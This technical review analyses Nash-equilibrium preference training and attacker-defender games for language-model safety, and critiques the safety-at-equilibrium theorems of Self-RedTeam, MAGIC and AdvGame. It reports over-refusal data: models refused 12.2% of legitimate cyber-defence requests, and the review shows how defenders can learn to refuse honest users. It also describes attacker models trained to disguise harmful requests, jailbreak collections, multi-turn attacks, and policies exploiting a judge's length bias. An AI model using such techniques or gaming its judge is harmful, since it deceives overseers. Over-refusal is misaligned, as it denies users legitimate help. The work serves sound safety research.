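In theory, the KL penalty makes the last iterate converge, but removing it lowered INPO's AlpacaEval score by only 1.0 point with the preference model and 2.2 with the reward model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this a clear margin, though it is about the size of the sampling error. Estimating win rates more precisely also made little difference. SPPO scored 28.5 when it estimated each win rate from five replies and 28.3 when it used two.

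INPO and online DPO both scored higher when the preference model replaced the reward model as judge. INPO gained 5.0 points on AlpacaEval and 3.1 on Arena-Hard, while online DPO gained 0.2 and 5.4. The two judges came from different training runs, so pairwise comparison itself may not explain the difference. In a more controlled test, Hosseini and colleagues trained both kinds of judge from the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same data. The replies the reward model chose from 128 candidates had an expected win rate of 64% against human-preferred answers, compared with 68% for the preference model's choices.

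INPO substantially outperformed online DPO with the same judge and the same number of rounds, which leaves the update rule as the remaining explanation. INPO plausibly does better because it trains more stably. Its loss ties the new policy to both the previous policy and the reference policy, and it asks for a fixed margin between winner and loser, whereas the DPO loss always rewards a wider margin. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) kept both ties but replaced the fixed margin with a DPO-style loss, and beat earlier preference methods on the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. This suggests that the ties matter more than the margin, at least for images. Either explanation would apply just as well if the target were an ordinary reward, so the experiments support INPO as a training method but don't show that it works because it aims for an equilibrium.

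### The learned judge is the weak premise

In all these experiments the payoff comes from a model of people's preferences. If that model's error is at most $\delta$ on every pair of replies, a policy that wins at least half the time according to the model wins at least $\tfrac12-\delta$ of the time according to people. But developers measure the model's average accuracy on replies that people have already compared, and training moves the policy to other replies. Any reply that the model overrates wins its comparisons and gains probability, so a more exact best response exploits the model's mistakes more.

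The third-round IPO model was the strongest of the eleven models in the Mistral table, according to PairRM. It beat the third-round SPPO model 55.2% of the time and its own first-round version 74.1% of the time. But its AlpacaEval score fell from 23.8 to 20.1 between those two IPO rounds, while its average reply grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. Wu and colleagues think IPO was exploiting PairRM's bias towards long answers.

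They argue that SPPO did not overfit in this way, because letting PairRM choose the best of 16 replies still raised the trained model's score from 28.5 to 32.1. This is reasonable evidence that PairRM's preferences still agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's after three short rounds, but it doesn't show what would happen closer to the equilibrium.

The summarisation results may show the same problem. Self-play scored 74.1% against the reward-trained policy under the judge used in training, but 48.9% under PaLM 2. Not all of the gap is exploitation, since the first figure includes the KL penalty and the reward-trained policy had learned from a different judge. Munos and colleagues also suspect "preference hacking" in a policy trained only against the fixed reference policy, which won 14.8% of the time against the reward-trained one. A simpler explanation is that this policy already beat the reference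 policy 94.3% of the time, and there is little left to learn from a fixed opponent as the win rate nears 100%.

The final judges in these studies are also language models, and a policy can score well with them without being better. On AlpacaEval, the 8-billion-parameter INPO model scored 42.6, above the 40.5 of Anthropic's much stronger Claude 3 Opus, but on Arena-Hard it scored 37.8 to Opus's 60.4. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be ideal and that they used PaLM 2 as a substitute.

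### Computing the equilibrium when the model answers

Hosseini and colleagues do not train a model. Their Best-of-Nash method, described in the second section, here solves the comparison table for 64 replies from an unmodified model. A second method, Nash mirror descent, replaces the exact solution with optimistic self-play on the same table and averages the iterates, which takes less computing time. In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 wrote the replies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then compared each chosen answer with a reference answer in both orders, counting a draw when its two verdicts differed. The results table gives wins plus half the draws over 100 prompts per dataset.

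| Dataset | Single reply | Highest average win rate | Best-of-Nash | Nash mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

The third column shows results for a much simpler rule, which picks the reply with the highest average win rate against the other 63. It does nearly as well as the equilibrium, and with 100 prompts the differences are within the sampling error. Hosseini and colleagues found that in 73.8% of their samples this reply was a Condorcet winner, in which case the two rules agree. They argue that the equilibrium is still worth computing for the remaining samples, where the simple rule has no guarantee, but any benefit there is too small to see clearly in these results.

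They also fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model with Nash-MD, using the same preference model. It scored about 41% on HelpSteer2, up from 34.2%, while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% without training. The fine-tuning made only one pass over the data, and the comparison leaves out the compute needed to answer prompts. Best-of-Nash needs 64 replies and 2,016 comparisons for every prompt.

These methods limit the harm from a bad judge mainly by using only replies that the original model would write, and Hosseini and colleagues concede that the methods may inherit the judge's biases. The guarantee is also weaker for general preferences than for rewards. The earlier bound on the duality gap is proportional to one over the probability of the rarest reply, whereas the best possible bound for reward-based selection grows at most with the square root of that number. With ten equally likely replies,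 the factors are 10 and about 3.2.

### Training against a judge that may be wrong

Ahmed and colleagues train a policy to maximise its payoff, including Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalties, against the worst combination of a rival policy and a preference table. The table can be any whose KL divergence from the estimated one, summed over all pairs of replies, is at most a budget $\rho$. Turning a 53% majority into a tie takes a divergence of about 0.002, while doing the same to a 75% majority takes 0.14. The policy therefore learns not to rely on narrow majorities, which may be noise. The four learners are the policy, its rival, the adversary that alters the table, and a multiplier that penalises the adversary for exceeding $\rho$.

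In simulated games with three replies and one narrow majority, the ordinary equilibrium method ended 0.032 below the best possible worst-case payoff at a budget of 0.2, while robust training ended 0.0014 below it. But when the judge was nearly right, with a true budget of 0.05, a policy trained for a budget of 0.4 did worse than the ordinary one on all 60 games.

A second experiment used 8,000 film-review prompts with eight candidate continuations each and three simulated groups of readers with different tastes. Ahmed and colleagues drew 600 random reweightings of the groups and counted those under which the robust policy beat the ordinary one. It did so in at least 76.6% of the reweightings in every setting, but this share does not measure the size of the wins.

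The most realistic test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on TL;DR, with PairRM as the training judge. Three outside models then compared its summaries with those of a Nash-MD model on 1,000 prompts.

| Training budget | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

Five of the six results are clear wins for robust training and one is a tie. None of the outside judges was used in training, so this is better evidence against overfitting than a win under PairRM would be. However, the robust run also trained a separate rival policy, whereas Nash-MD plays against a mixture, so the altered preference tables may not account for all of the wins.

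Ahmed and colleagues state that their experiments do not verify any guarantee. Their theorem covers the average iterate over a fixed list of replies per prompt, and it allows a shortfall of at least $\rho/(4\beta)$ unless a further condition holds. In the simulated games, where $\rho = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$, this shortfall is at least 1, the whole range of a win rate. The budget also suits scattered errors better than a shared bias. If a judge's length bias shifted the win rate by 10 points in all 28 pairs among eight equally good replies, correcting it would use a budget of about 0.56, eleven times the larger budget in the Qwen experiment.

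### Work at industrial laboratories

Most of the Nash-MD team worked at Google DeepMind, and several of INPO's developers worked at Tencent AI Lab. Both papers cover research on small models. Nash-MD's experiments were a proof of concept, and INPO's used an 8-billion-parameter open model. Neither paper describes using an equilibrium method to train a commercial product.

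## The attacker-defender game and the claim of safety at equilibrium

In the preference game, both players answer the same prompt and neither chooses it. Red-teaming needs a different game because it looks for prompts that cause unsafe replies. Three recent training systems, Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame, use a game between an attacker and a defender, and each includes an analysis of the game's equilibrium. The theorems for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC go further than any result in preference training. Under these theorems, the equilibrium defender replies safely to every possible prompt, whereas an equilibrium policy in the preference game only ties with its best rival.

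### Moves and payoffs

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, define the game behind Self-RedTeam. The attacker draws a prompt $x$ from its policy $\rho$. The defender reads $x$ and draws a reply $y$ from its policy $\pi(\cdot|x)$. A judge then gives the pair a score $r(x,y)$, which is −1 if the reply is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one, so the game is zero-sum:

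$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Because the defender moves second, its strategy specifies a distribution over replies to every prompt the attacker could send, including those the attacker never sends. The attacker does best by sending the prompt whose best reply has the lowest score, and that score is the value of the game.

In training, the attacker receives a seed, which is a plain request, and rewrites it. Half of the seeds are harmful and half are harmless. A defender that met only harmful requests could win by refusing everything, so the attacker also scores when it gets the defender to refuse a harmless one.

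The defender can also move first. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) treats a conversation as a game tree in which, each round, the defender commits to a reply and the attacker reads it before choosing the next prompt. This setup fits an attacker who probes a model over many turns, whereas the theorems for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC cover one prompt and one reply.

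### The proof for Self-RedTeam and its premises

According to Theorem 1 of Liu, Jiang and colleagues, the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least 0 at a Nash equilibrium. The proof is by contradiction. If the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt $x_0$, an attacker could send $x_0$ every time and hold the score to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as any other attacker, so the equilibrium score must also be −1. But a defender that refuses everything would score at least 0 against the same attacker. The defender could gain by switching, so the two players were not at an equilibrium.

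"Safe" here means that the judge gives the reply a score of at least 0. The equilibrium defender can therefore give a harmful reply if the judge scores it as safe. The attacker has no incentive to elicit such replies either, because it gets no reward for them, so the game can remove only the failures that the judge already recognises.

The proof also needs a refusal to score at least 0 on every prompt. Liu, Jiang and colleagues assume it scores exactly 0, as a reply that is safe but not useful, and they note that most reward models in safety training rate both harmfulness and helpfulness. If the judge scored every reply to even one prompt as −1, refusals included, the attacker could always send that prompt. The value of the game would then be −1, no other prompt could lower it, and the defender could reply to the other prompts in any way without leaving the equilibrium.

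The argument also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, since it relies on an attacker that always sends $x_0$. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker receives a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$ for departing from its reference policy. Always sending a prompt that the reference policy writes with probability $e^{-100}$ incurs a penalty of 1, which equals the attacker's gain from turning a refusal worth 0 into an unsafe reply worth −1. An ordinary 200-token text can be that improbable. The penalised game therefore gives the attacker no incentive to always send one particular long prompt, although it may still find a family of similar prompts that work.

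Finally, the players have to reach the equilibrium. Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that training converges to one. The proof extends to near-equilibria. If the attacker could gain at most $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy and the defender at most $\delta$, the defender's average score on every prompt is at least $-(\varepsilon+\delta)$. On prompts where no reply scores above 0, the probability of an unsafe reply is then at most $\varepsilon+\delta$. But to know $\varepsilon$, a developer would have to know how well the best possible attacker does, which is what red-teaming is meant to measure.

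### Constraints that the proof breaks

Besides the judge's safety score, the training rewards give both players points for keeping to a required format, and give the attacker points when its rewritten prompt falls in the same class as the seed, harmful or harmless. These extra terms are not zero-sum. In an appendix, Liu, Jiang and colleagues propose treating them as constraints on the policies each player may use. For example, the attacker must stay capable of writing harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. The constrained game is still zero-sum, and they conclude that the theorem applies to it "verbatim".

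The proof of safety at equilibrium doesn't quite work, because it relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the constraints forbid. The argument can be repaired with a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely. Such a defender exists only if the constraints allow refusing every prompt that has no safe answer. This condition is plausible for most requests but doubtful when the same answer can help or harm, depending on who asked.

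In practice, training replaces the constraints with penalties, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues argue that large enough penalties keep the solution close to that of the constrained game. As evidence that their penalties are large enough, they report that the defender's share of harmless replies settles near 100% during training and that the defender improves on safety benchmarks. The training figure is weak evidence, because it measures the defender only against the attacker it trained with, and an equilibrium has to hold against every attacker.

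### A defender that is unsafe half the time

Even if all of these premises hold, the theorem has a gap because its proof treats the defender's reply to $x_0$ as fixed, with a single score, whereas a language model draws its replies at random. For example, a game could have two prompts, A and B. The only safe reply to A is a refusal, while B has a safe answer that scores 1.

| | Refusal | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | Attacker | Defender |
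|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0 | none | −1 | always sends A | always refuses |
| Prompt B | 0 | 1 | −1 | never sends B | safe half the time, unsafe half the time |

Neither player can gain by deviating alone. The defender already has the best possible score on A, and a better plan for B wouldn't help it because the attacker never sends B. If the attacker switched to B, the average score would still be 0. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though this defender gives an unsafe answer to B half of the time.

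For a defender that randomises, the proof establishes only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) criticise Self-RedTeam's theorem for this in *MAGIC*, saying it allows individual unsafe replies as long as safe ones compensate for them. If safe replies to a prompt score at most $g$, an average of at least 0 allows unsafe replies with probability up to $g/(1+g)$, which is 50% for $g=1$, 9% for $g=0.1$ and 0% for $g=0$. Rewarding good answers more than refusals keeps a defender useful, but it also raises the share of unsafe replies that the proof allows.

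The rewards that Liu, Jiang and colleagues use in training happen to narrow this gap. They add a harmfulness part, worth plus or minus $h$, and a refusal part, worth plus or minus $f$:

| | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | $h+f$ | $h-f$ | $-h-f$ |
| Harmless prompt | $h-f$ | $h+f$ | $-h+f$ |

The best reply to any prompt, harmful or harmless, scores $h+f$. The attacker therefore cannot lower the defender's best possible score by choosing a different prompt. The value of the game is $h+f$, and the defender can guarantee it only if it always gives a best reply. With these scores, an equilibrium defender refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one.

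This depends on the judge labeling every prompt and its answers consistently. Suppose the judge labels one prompt harmless but labels every real answer to it harmful, and let $h=f=1$. Refusing that prompt and answering it both score 0. The attacker can always send it, so the value of the game drops to 0. The defender can then comply with openly harmful prompts half the time, because the average of 2 and −2 is also 0. This is the same problem as in the example with prompts A and B, now caused by a single prompt that is hard for the judge to classify.

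### Requiring the best reply to every prompt

Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a standard way in game theory to rule out plans that are bad only in response to moves the first player never makes. It requires the second mover to reply optimally to every possible first move. Wen and colleagues adopt this definition for MAGIC. For each prompt separately, the defender must choose the distribution over replies with the highest expected score, and the attacker must choose its best policy against that defender. In the example, the defender must now give the safe answer to B every time, even though the attacker still sends only A.

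Their Theorem 3.2 states that if every prompt has some refusal or safe fallback with a score of at least 0, then every reply a subgame-perfect defender gives also scores at least 0. To prove it, take any prompt and let $M$ be the highest score that any reply to it can get. The defender can average $M$ by always giving the best reply, so giving a lower-scoring reply with positive probability would not be optimal. Every reply it gives therefore scores $M$, which is at least the fallback's score and so at least 0.

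The theorem covers defenders that randomise, and it also limits the effect of a badly judged prompt. If the judge scores every reply to one prompt as −1, the defender fails on that prompt but remains safe on the rest.

The proof uses only the condition that the defender is optimal on each prompt, so the result holds whatever the attacker does, and would hold even without an attacker. The theorem therefore establishes little more than that a defender with perfect replies has no bad ones. It does not show how to train a network to reply optimally to every prompt, which remains difficult. Wen and colleagues call the exact equilibrium generally intractable for language models and approximate it by training the attacker and defender alternately, freezing one while the other trains. The defender trains only on prompts that the current attacker writes, whereas the theorem requires it to be optimal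 on all prompts.

MAGIC also keeps several assumptions from Self-RedTeam. "Safe" still means a judge score of at least 0. MAGIC uses the same two-part reward as the table above, so $h$ must be larger than $f$. If the two were equal, a harmful answer to a harmless request would score 0 and count as safe. If $f$ were larger, refusing a harmless request would score below 0, so refusal would no longer be a valid fallback. However, MAGIC takes the label "harmful" or "harmless" from the seed, which the defender never sees, while Self-RedTeam takes it from the attacker's finished prompt. The theorem assumes that the score depends only on the prompt and the reply. This assumption fails if two seeds with different labels can lead to the same prompt.

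Both theorems also let the defender use any policy. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game in which the defender has a limited budget of effort to spread over harmful intents and the ways of disguising them. In that game, the attacker keeps an advantage at equilibrium, and the advantage grows with the number of disguises.

A KL penalty on the attacker has an effect similar to subgame perfection. The penalised attacker puts some probability on every prompt its reference policy could write, so the defender has to respond well to all of them. Suppose the attacker's reference policy writes A and B equally often and $\beta = 0.1$. If the defender is unsafe on B half the time, the attacker is indifferent between the prompts and sends B half the time, which gives the defender a strong incentive to improve. Once the defender answers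 B safely, the attacker sends B about once in 22,000 prompts. That probability is enough for the theory, but training would rarely sample B. The best argument for training against a live attacker is that it would send B more often if the defender became less safe on B.

### Payoffs that do not cancel out

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) reject the zero-sum game. In their system, AdvGame, the defender should comply with a harmless request and deflect a harmful one by offering safe information on a related subject. A judge compares pairs of replies instead of scoring them one at a time. In a zero-sum version, the attacker would win whenever the defender did badly. The easiest way to win may be to make the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. An attacker that learns this stops looking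 for prompts that draw out harmful information, and the defender gets no practice against them.

AdvGame instead swaps the two goals, so the attacker's goal is for the defender to comply on a harmful seed and deflect on a harmless one. A simple set of scores for a harmful seed shows the difference.

| Defender's reply | Defender's score | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
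| Harmful compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker gets the same reward whether the defender complies with a harmful request or outputs gibberish, while the AdvGame attacker gains only from compliance. The defender's and AdvGame attacker's scores sum to 1 in the first two rows but to 0 in the third, so the game is not zero-sum. A separate judge checks that the rewritten prompt is faithful to the seed, and an unfaithful prompt always loses to a faithful one. Without this check, the attacker could win on a harmful seed by asking for something harmless.

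The gibberish argument concerns training more than equilibrium. The defender's goal is the same in both versions, and a defender that replies optimally never writes gibberish, whatever the attacker's goal. Paulus and colleagues argue that in practice, training with a zero-sum attacker would not approximate the equilibrium well. How far this applies to Self-RedTeam depends on how its judge labels gibberish. If the judge labels it as harmless and not a refusal, a gibberish reply to a harmless prompt earns the defender full reward, so the attacker gains nothing from it and the defender has no reason to avoid it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that training on the game reward alone could damage ordinary conversation, and they added a supervised loss on good replies to prevent this.

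Giving up the zero-sum game removes some guarantees. The best attacker in a zero-sum game is also the worst case for the defender, so its success measures the most harm an attacker can do. AdvGame's attacker looks for one kind of failure on each kind of seed, so its lack of success doesn't show whether the defender is vulnerable to the others. Von Neumann's theorem and Robinson's convergence result for fictitious play also no longer apply. The order in which the players commit may therefore matter, which is important because a developer releases a fixed model and attackers study it afterwards.

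### One network or two

Self-RedTeam trains a single network as both attacker and defender, using an instruction to switch roles. Unlike the preference game, where symmetry makes one learner enough, this game is asymmetric because attacking and defending are different tasks with opposite rewards.

Paulus and colleagues object that shared parameters tie the two objectives together and let each role's gradients affect the other. They also warn of degenerate solutions, such as an attacker that refuses to write attacks because the same network is learning to refuse. In a footnote, they argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted correctly is necessarily unsafe as a defender. A user who found the right instruction could ask the released model to play the attacker. Wen and colleagues also use two separate models because they worry about conflicting gradients.

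Sharing one network between attacker and defender is harmless in theory if the network can behave completely independently under each role's instructions, because it then amounts to two policies. Real networks are not that independent. A Nash equilibrium concerns deviations by one player alone, but almost any update to a shared network changes both players. Sharing lets Liu, Jiang and colleagues store and train one model instead of two. They found it critical to normalise the training signal separately for each role.

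### Whether the defender's best policy depends on the attacker

Paulus and colleagues derive AdvGame's equilibrium in two steps. They first observe that the defender's problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt and conclude that its solution doesn't depend on the attacker. Because of the KL penalty, each of these problems has exactly one solution, and together these solutions make up the defender's policy $\pi^*$. The researchers then find the attacker's best policy against $\pi^*$, which is also unique, and these two policies form the only Nash equilibrium.

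If this is right, the attacker only determines which prompts the defender trains on, because the best reply to each prompt is the same whoever sends it and however often. That may still matter a great deal for a real network, which can't train on every prompt and has to generalise from those it sees. But the benefit would come from good training data, and the equilibrium would add nothing to a defender trained well on a broad enough set of fixed prompts.

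The derivation has a flaw, however. Its optimal defender, $\pi^*(\cdot|c,s,x)$, depends on the seed $s$ and the seed's class $c$ (harmful or harmless), but the defender in the game sees only the prompt $x$. The equilibrium defender therefore uses information that no deployed model has, and it isn't one of the strategies that the game allows. Paulus and colleagues note in their appendix that the trained model has to infer the class and the seed from the prompt, and that optimal behaviour "requires knowledge of the original seed".

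A defender that sees only $x$ has to average over the seeds that might lie behind it. Its best policy against a given attacker is

$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_{c,s}P(c,s|x)\,R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)\Big),\qquad P(c,s|x)\;\propto\;\xi(c,s)\,\rho(x|c,s)$$

where $R_{\text{def}}$ is the defender's reward and $\xi(c,s)$ is the share of each seed in the data. The attacker's policy $\rho$ appears in the weights. If the attacker starts to turn more harmful seeds into the prompt $x$, then $x$ becomes stronger evidence of harm, and the best reply changes. The two-step derivation fails because neither player's policy can be worked out first.

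The independence claim holds when the prompt reveals everything relevant about the seed. Self-RedTeam meets this condition by definition, because its judge labels the prompt that the defender sees. This assumes that harmful intent is always legible in the text. AdvGame's faithfulness check brings it closer to the condition by giving no reward for rewrites that lose the seed's meaning. But the attacker is otherwise rewarded for making the defender mistake one class for the other, which encourages it to find prompts that are faithful to a harmful seed but could equally well have come from a harmless one.

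### When honest and dishonest users send the same prompt

A small example shows how hidden intent weakens the guarantee. Suppose that 90 of 100 users are honest and 10 are adversaries, and that 54 of the honest users and all 10 adversaries send the same ambiguous prompt. The defender gains 1 point for helping an honest user, loses $L$ points for helping an adversary and gets 0 for refusing. Since it can't tell the senders apart, it has to treat all 64 alike. Complying scores $54-10L$, so the defender does better to comply whenever $L$ is below 5.4, even though this helps all 10 adversaries.

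At $L=3$, the defender complies and scores 24, and every adversary gets a harmful answer. Subgame perfection doesn't rule this out, because the defender has replied optimally to the prompt. The defender could always refuse and score 0, which is the fallback both theorems require. The theorems still don't apply, because the same reply to the same prompt is harmful for 10 senders and harmless for 54, and only the average score is at least 0.

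At $L=10$, the defender's best reply depends on how many of the 10 adversaries use the ambiguous prompt. If 5 use it, complying scores 4 and the defender should comply. If 6 use it, complying scores −6 and the defender should refuse. An adversary who asks openly gets a refusal anyway and loses nothing by trying the ambiguous prompt, so all 10 will use it if there is any chance of an answer. At equilibrium the defender refuses everyone, which is safe but leaves 54 honest users without an answer.

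The mix of harmful and harmless seeds in training also changes the result. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC train on equal numbers of each. With 50 of each and the same behaviour, the defender faces 30 honest prompts and 50 harmful ones, so it refuses when $L$ is above 0.6. For any $L$ between 0.6 and 5.4, the defender therefore learns to refuse a prompt that it should answer in a population where 90% of users are honest.

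Refusals of this kind are a practical problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber defence competition, where every request was legitimate, and found that models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words associated with attacks, compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without such words. The models seem to have treated these words as evidence of intent to attack.

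The example gives the defender only two options, and a third can make the problem easier. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question whose purpose was unclear but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. They blame training that centres on the user's intent. Their alternative, used for GPT-5, judges the reply itself, with a reward equal to its helpfulness multiplied by its safety. When a full answer would be unsafe, the model can still earn a reward for giving general information or for refusing and offering useful alternatives. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, this method improved safety on ambiguous prompts and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones.

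Suppose, in the example, that a restricted answer is worth half a point to an honest user and nothing to an adversary. It scores 27 for any $L$, so it always beats refusing, and it beats the full answer when $L$ is above 2.7. The defender no longer has to guess who is asking. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC discourage restricted answers on prompts they label harmful by scoring a safe answer $h-f$ and a refusal $h+f$. AdvGame's preference for deflection is closer to this approach.

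The benefit disappears if the restricted answer is half as useful to adversaries as a full answer. It then scores $27-5L$, and the defender should refuse above $L=5.4$, as before. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version. On the ambiguous versions, general answers that stayed on the risky topic were often unsafe even though they contained no instructions, because they could still reveal mechanisms or weak points. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that were unsafe much less often.

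## Experiments that train attacker and defender together

Researchers have tested attacker-defender training on small open models by measuring how often the defender fails against a given set of attacks. Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame on models with 7 and 8 billion, and Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC on models with 7 to 14 billion. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth system, AdvGRPO.

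### One training round of Self-RedTeam

1. Training draws a seed from 26,000 plain requests in WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful requests and of harmless ones that resemble them. Half of the seeds are harmful.
2. In the attacker role, the model reasons in private and then rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious while staying harmless.
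3. The same model, now with the defender's instructions, receives the rewritten prompt without the attacker's reasoning. It also reasons in private before it replies.
4. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. It doesn't read either player's reasoning.
5. These three labels determine both players' scores, and the next update changes the one network that plays both roles.

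The attacker earns points for keeping its prompt in the same class as the seed, because harmless seeds can only prevent blanket refusal if the attacker leaves them harmless.

Before each update, training converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse than average a prompt or reply did. Liu and colleagues compute the average separately for each role. With a single average, a defender that won most rounds would get positive advantages for nearly all its replies, good or bad, and the attacker would get negative advantages for nearly all its prompts.

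Training also includes 30,000 replies that the model wrote before the game began, to preserve its ability to hold ordinary conversations. The table shows how each component affects Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. "Static attacks" means that only the defender trains, on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts shared online.

| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | AlpacaEval |
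|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9 |
| Static attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0 |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 8.2% | 94.8% | 37.7 |
| Static attacks and old replies | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5 |
| Self-play and old replies (full method) | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows. Self-play lowers attack success on WildJailbreak by 13 points, but it also makes the model refuse 2% more of the harmless prompts. It makes no difference on DAN. It lowers attack success by 4 points on the adversarial prompts of WildGuardTest and by 2 points on those of HarmBench, two other standard collections of harmful requests.

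Training on old replies restores the AlpacaEval score but loses 10 points of safety on WildJailbreak. Hidden reasoning isn't necessary for safety on this model, since attacks succeed less often against the version without it than against the full method. It matters more for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 52.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts without hidden reasoning and 93.6% with the full method.

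Self-RedTeam also works on a model that starts with almost no safety training. Liu and colleagues applied it to a version of Llama whose refusals other developers had removed. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 99.1% to 24.0%, and the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell from 99.2% to 80.6%.

Self-RedTeam trains on exchanges of one prompt and one reply, and its gains shrink when the attacker can hold a conversation. X-Teaming, which uses GPT-4o to plan attacks over several turns, succeeded 88% of the time against the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 80% after Self-RedTeam training. On the 14-billion-parameter model, its success rate fell from 76% to 66%. The success rate of PAIR, in which a model repeatedly refines a single prompt, fell further, from 30.5% to 18.5% on the 7-billion-parameter model.

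### What the other systems change

AdvGame trains an attacker and a defender as two separate networks. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two replies to each. A judge, a language model with 32 or 70 billion parameters, picks the better reply to each prompt, and the defender trains on those choices with the DPO loss. The judge then compares the two prompts by the defender's better reply to each, so a prompt has to succeed even against that reply. Both networks update in the same step.

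The prompts and replies come from copies of the attacker and defender whose parameters are a moving average of those in training. Paulus and colleagues take this idea from Nash-EMA, which used it in preference games. At the reported decay rate of 0.95, the average covers roughly the last 20 of up to 1,000 steps. The formula as printed puts 95% of the weight on the newest parameters, which would make the average even shorter. It therefore serves more to stabilise training than to approximate fictitious play, which averages over the whole history.

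MAGIC also has two networks but trains them in turns. Llama 3.1 refuses most requests to rewrite a harmful prompt, so Wen and colleagues first train the attacker on examples. These are 8,800 existing adversarial prompts in 20 styles, with reasoning supplied by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 20,000 rewritten harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues solved the same problem by starting their Llama attacker from a version without refusals.

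MAGIC uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several outputs for the same input and scores each against the group's average. It trains one model at a time and freezes the other. On its turn, the defender writes a group of replies to each attack, and the attacker writes a group of attacks for each seed. Only the attacker reasons in private, because Wen and colleagues found that making the defender do so hurt its general ability.

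Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable in their setup, and Bullwinkel and colleagues set out to make it work. In AdvGRPO, GPT-4.1 gives several scores, such as how far a reply serves the harmful goal and how faithful the attacker's prompt is. Training normalises each score separately before adding them, so that a score with little variation still counts. The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1, then training alternates between attacker and defender every ten steps.

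The early training matters because GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of replies. If every attack fails, all the defender's replies get about the same score and the defender learns nothing. On harmful goals from AdvBench, another standard set, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen attacker succeeded against GPT-4.1 15.8% of the time before training and 72.5% afterwards. Removing a model's refusals did not make it a good attacker, as an uncensored 8-billion-parameter Llama succeeded only 14.1% of the time.

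WaltzRL, as Paulus and colleagues describe it, trains a safety judge and the defender together in a collaborative game rather than an adversarial one. It therefore has no opponent whose success could measure the defender's weaknesses. The theorems about safety at equilibrium don't apply to it, because they depend on such an opponent or on a perfect defender.

### The same defender under four judges

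All four groups trained Qwen2.5-7B as a defender, but each scored it differently. The table gives each group's own measurements.

| Evaluation | Judge | Defender | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | WildGuard for most tests | Original | 86.4% | 39.0% | 99.2% |
| | | Self-RedTeam | 48.9% | 22.2% | 97.9% |
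| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3Guard | Original | 70.1% | 32.7% | 99.2% |
| | | Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 32.3% | 98.0% |
| | | MAGIC | 19.8% | 4.3% | 96.8% |
| Paulus and colleagues | GPT-4o | Original | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100.0% |
| | | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% |
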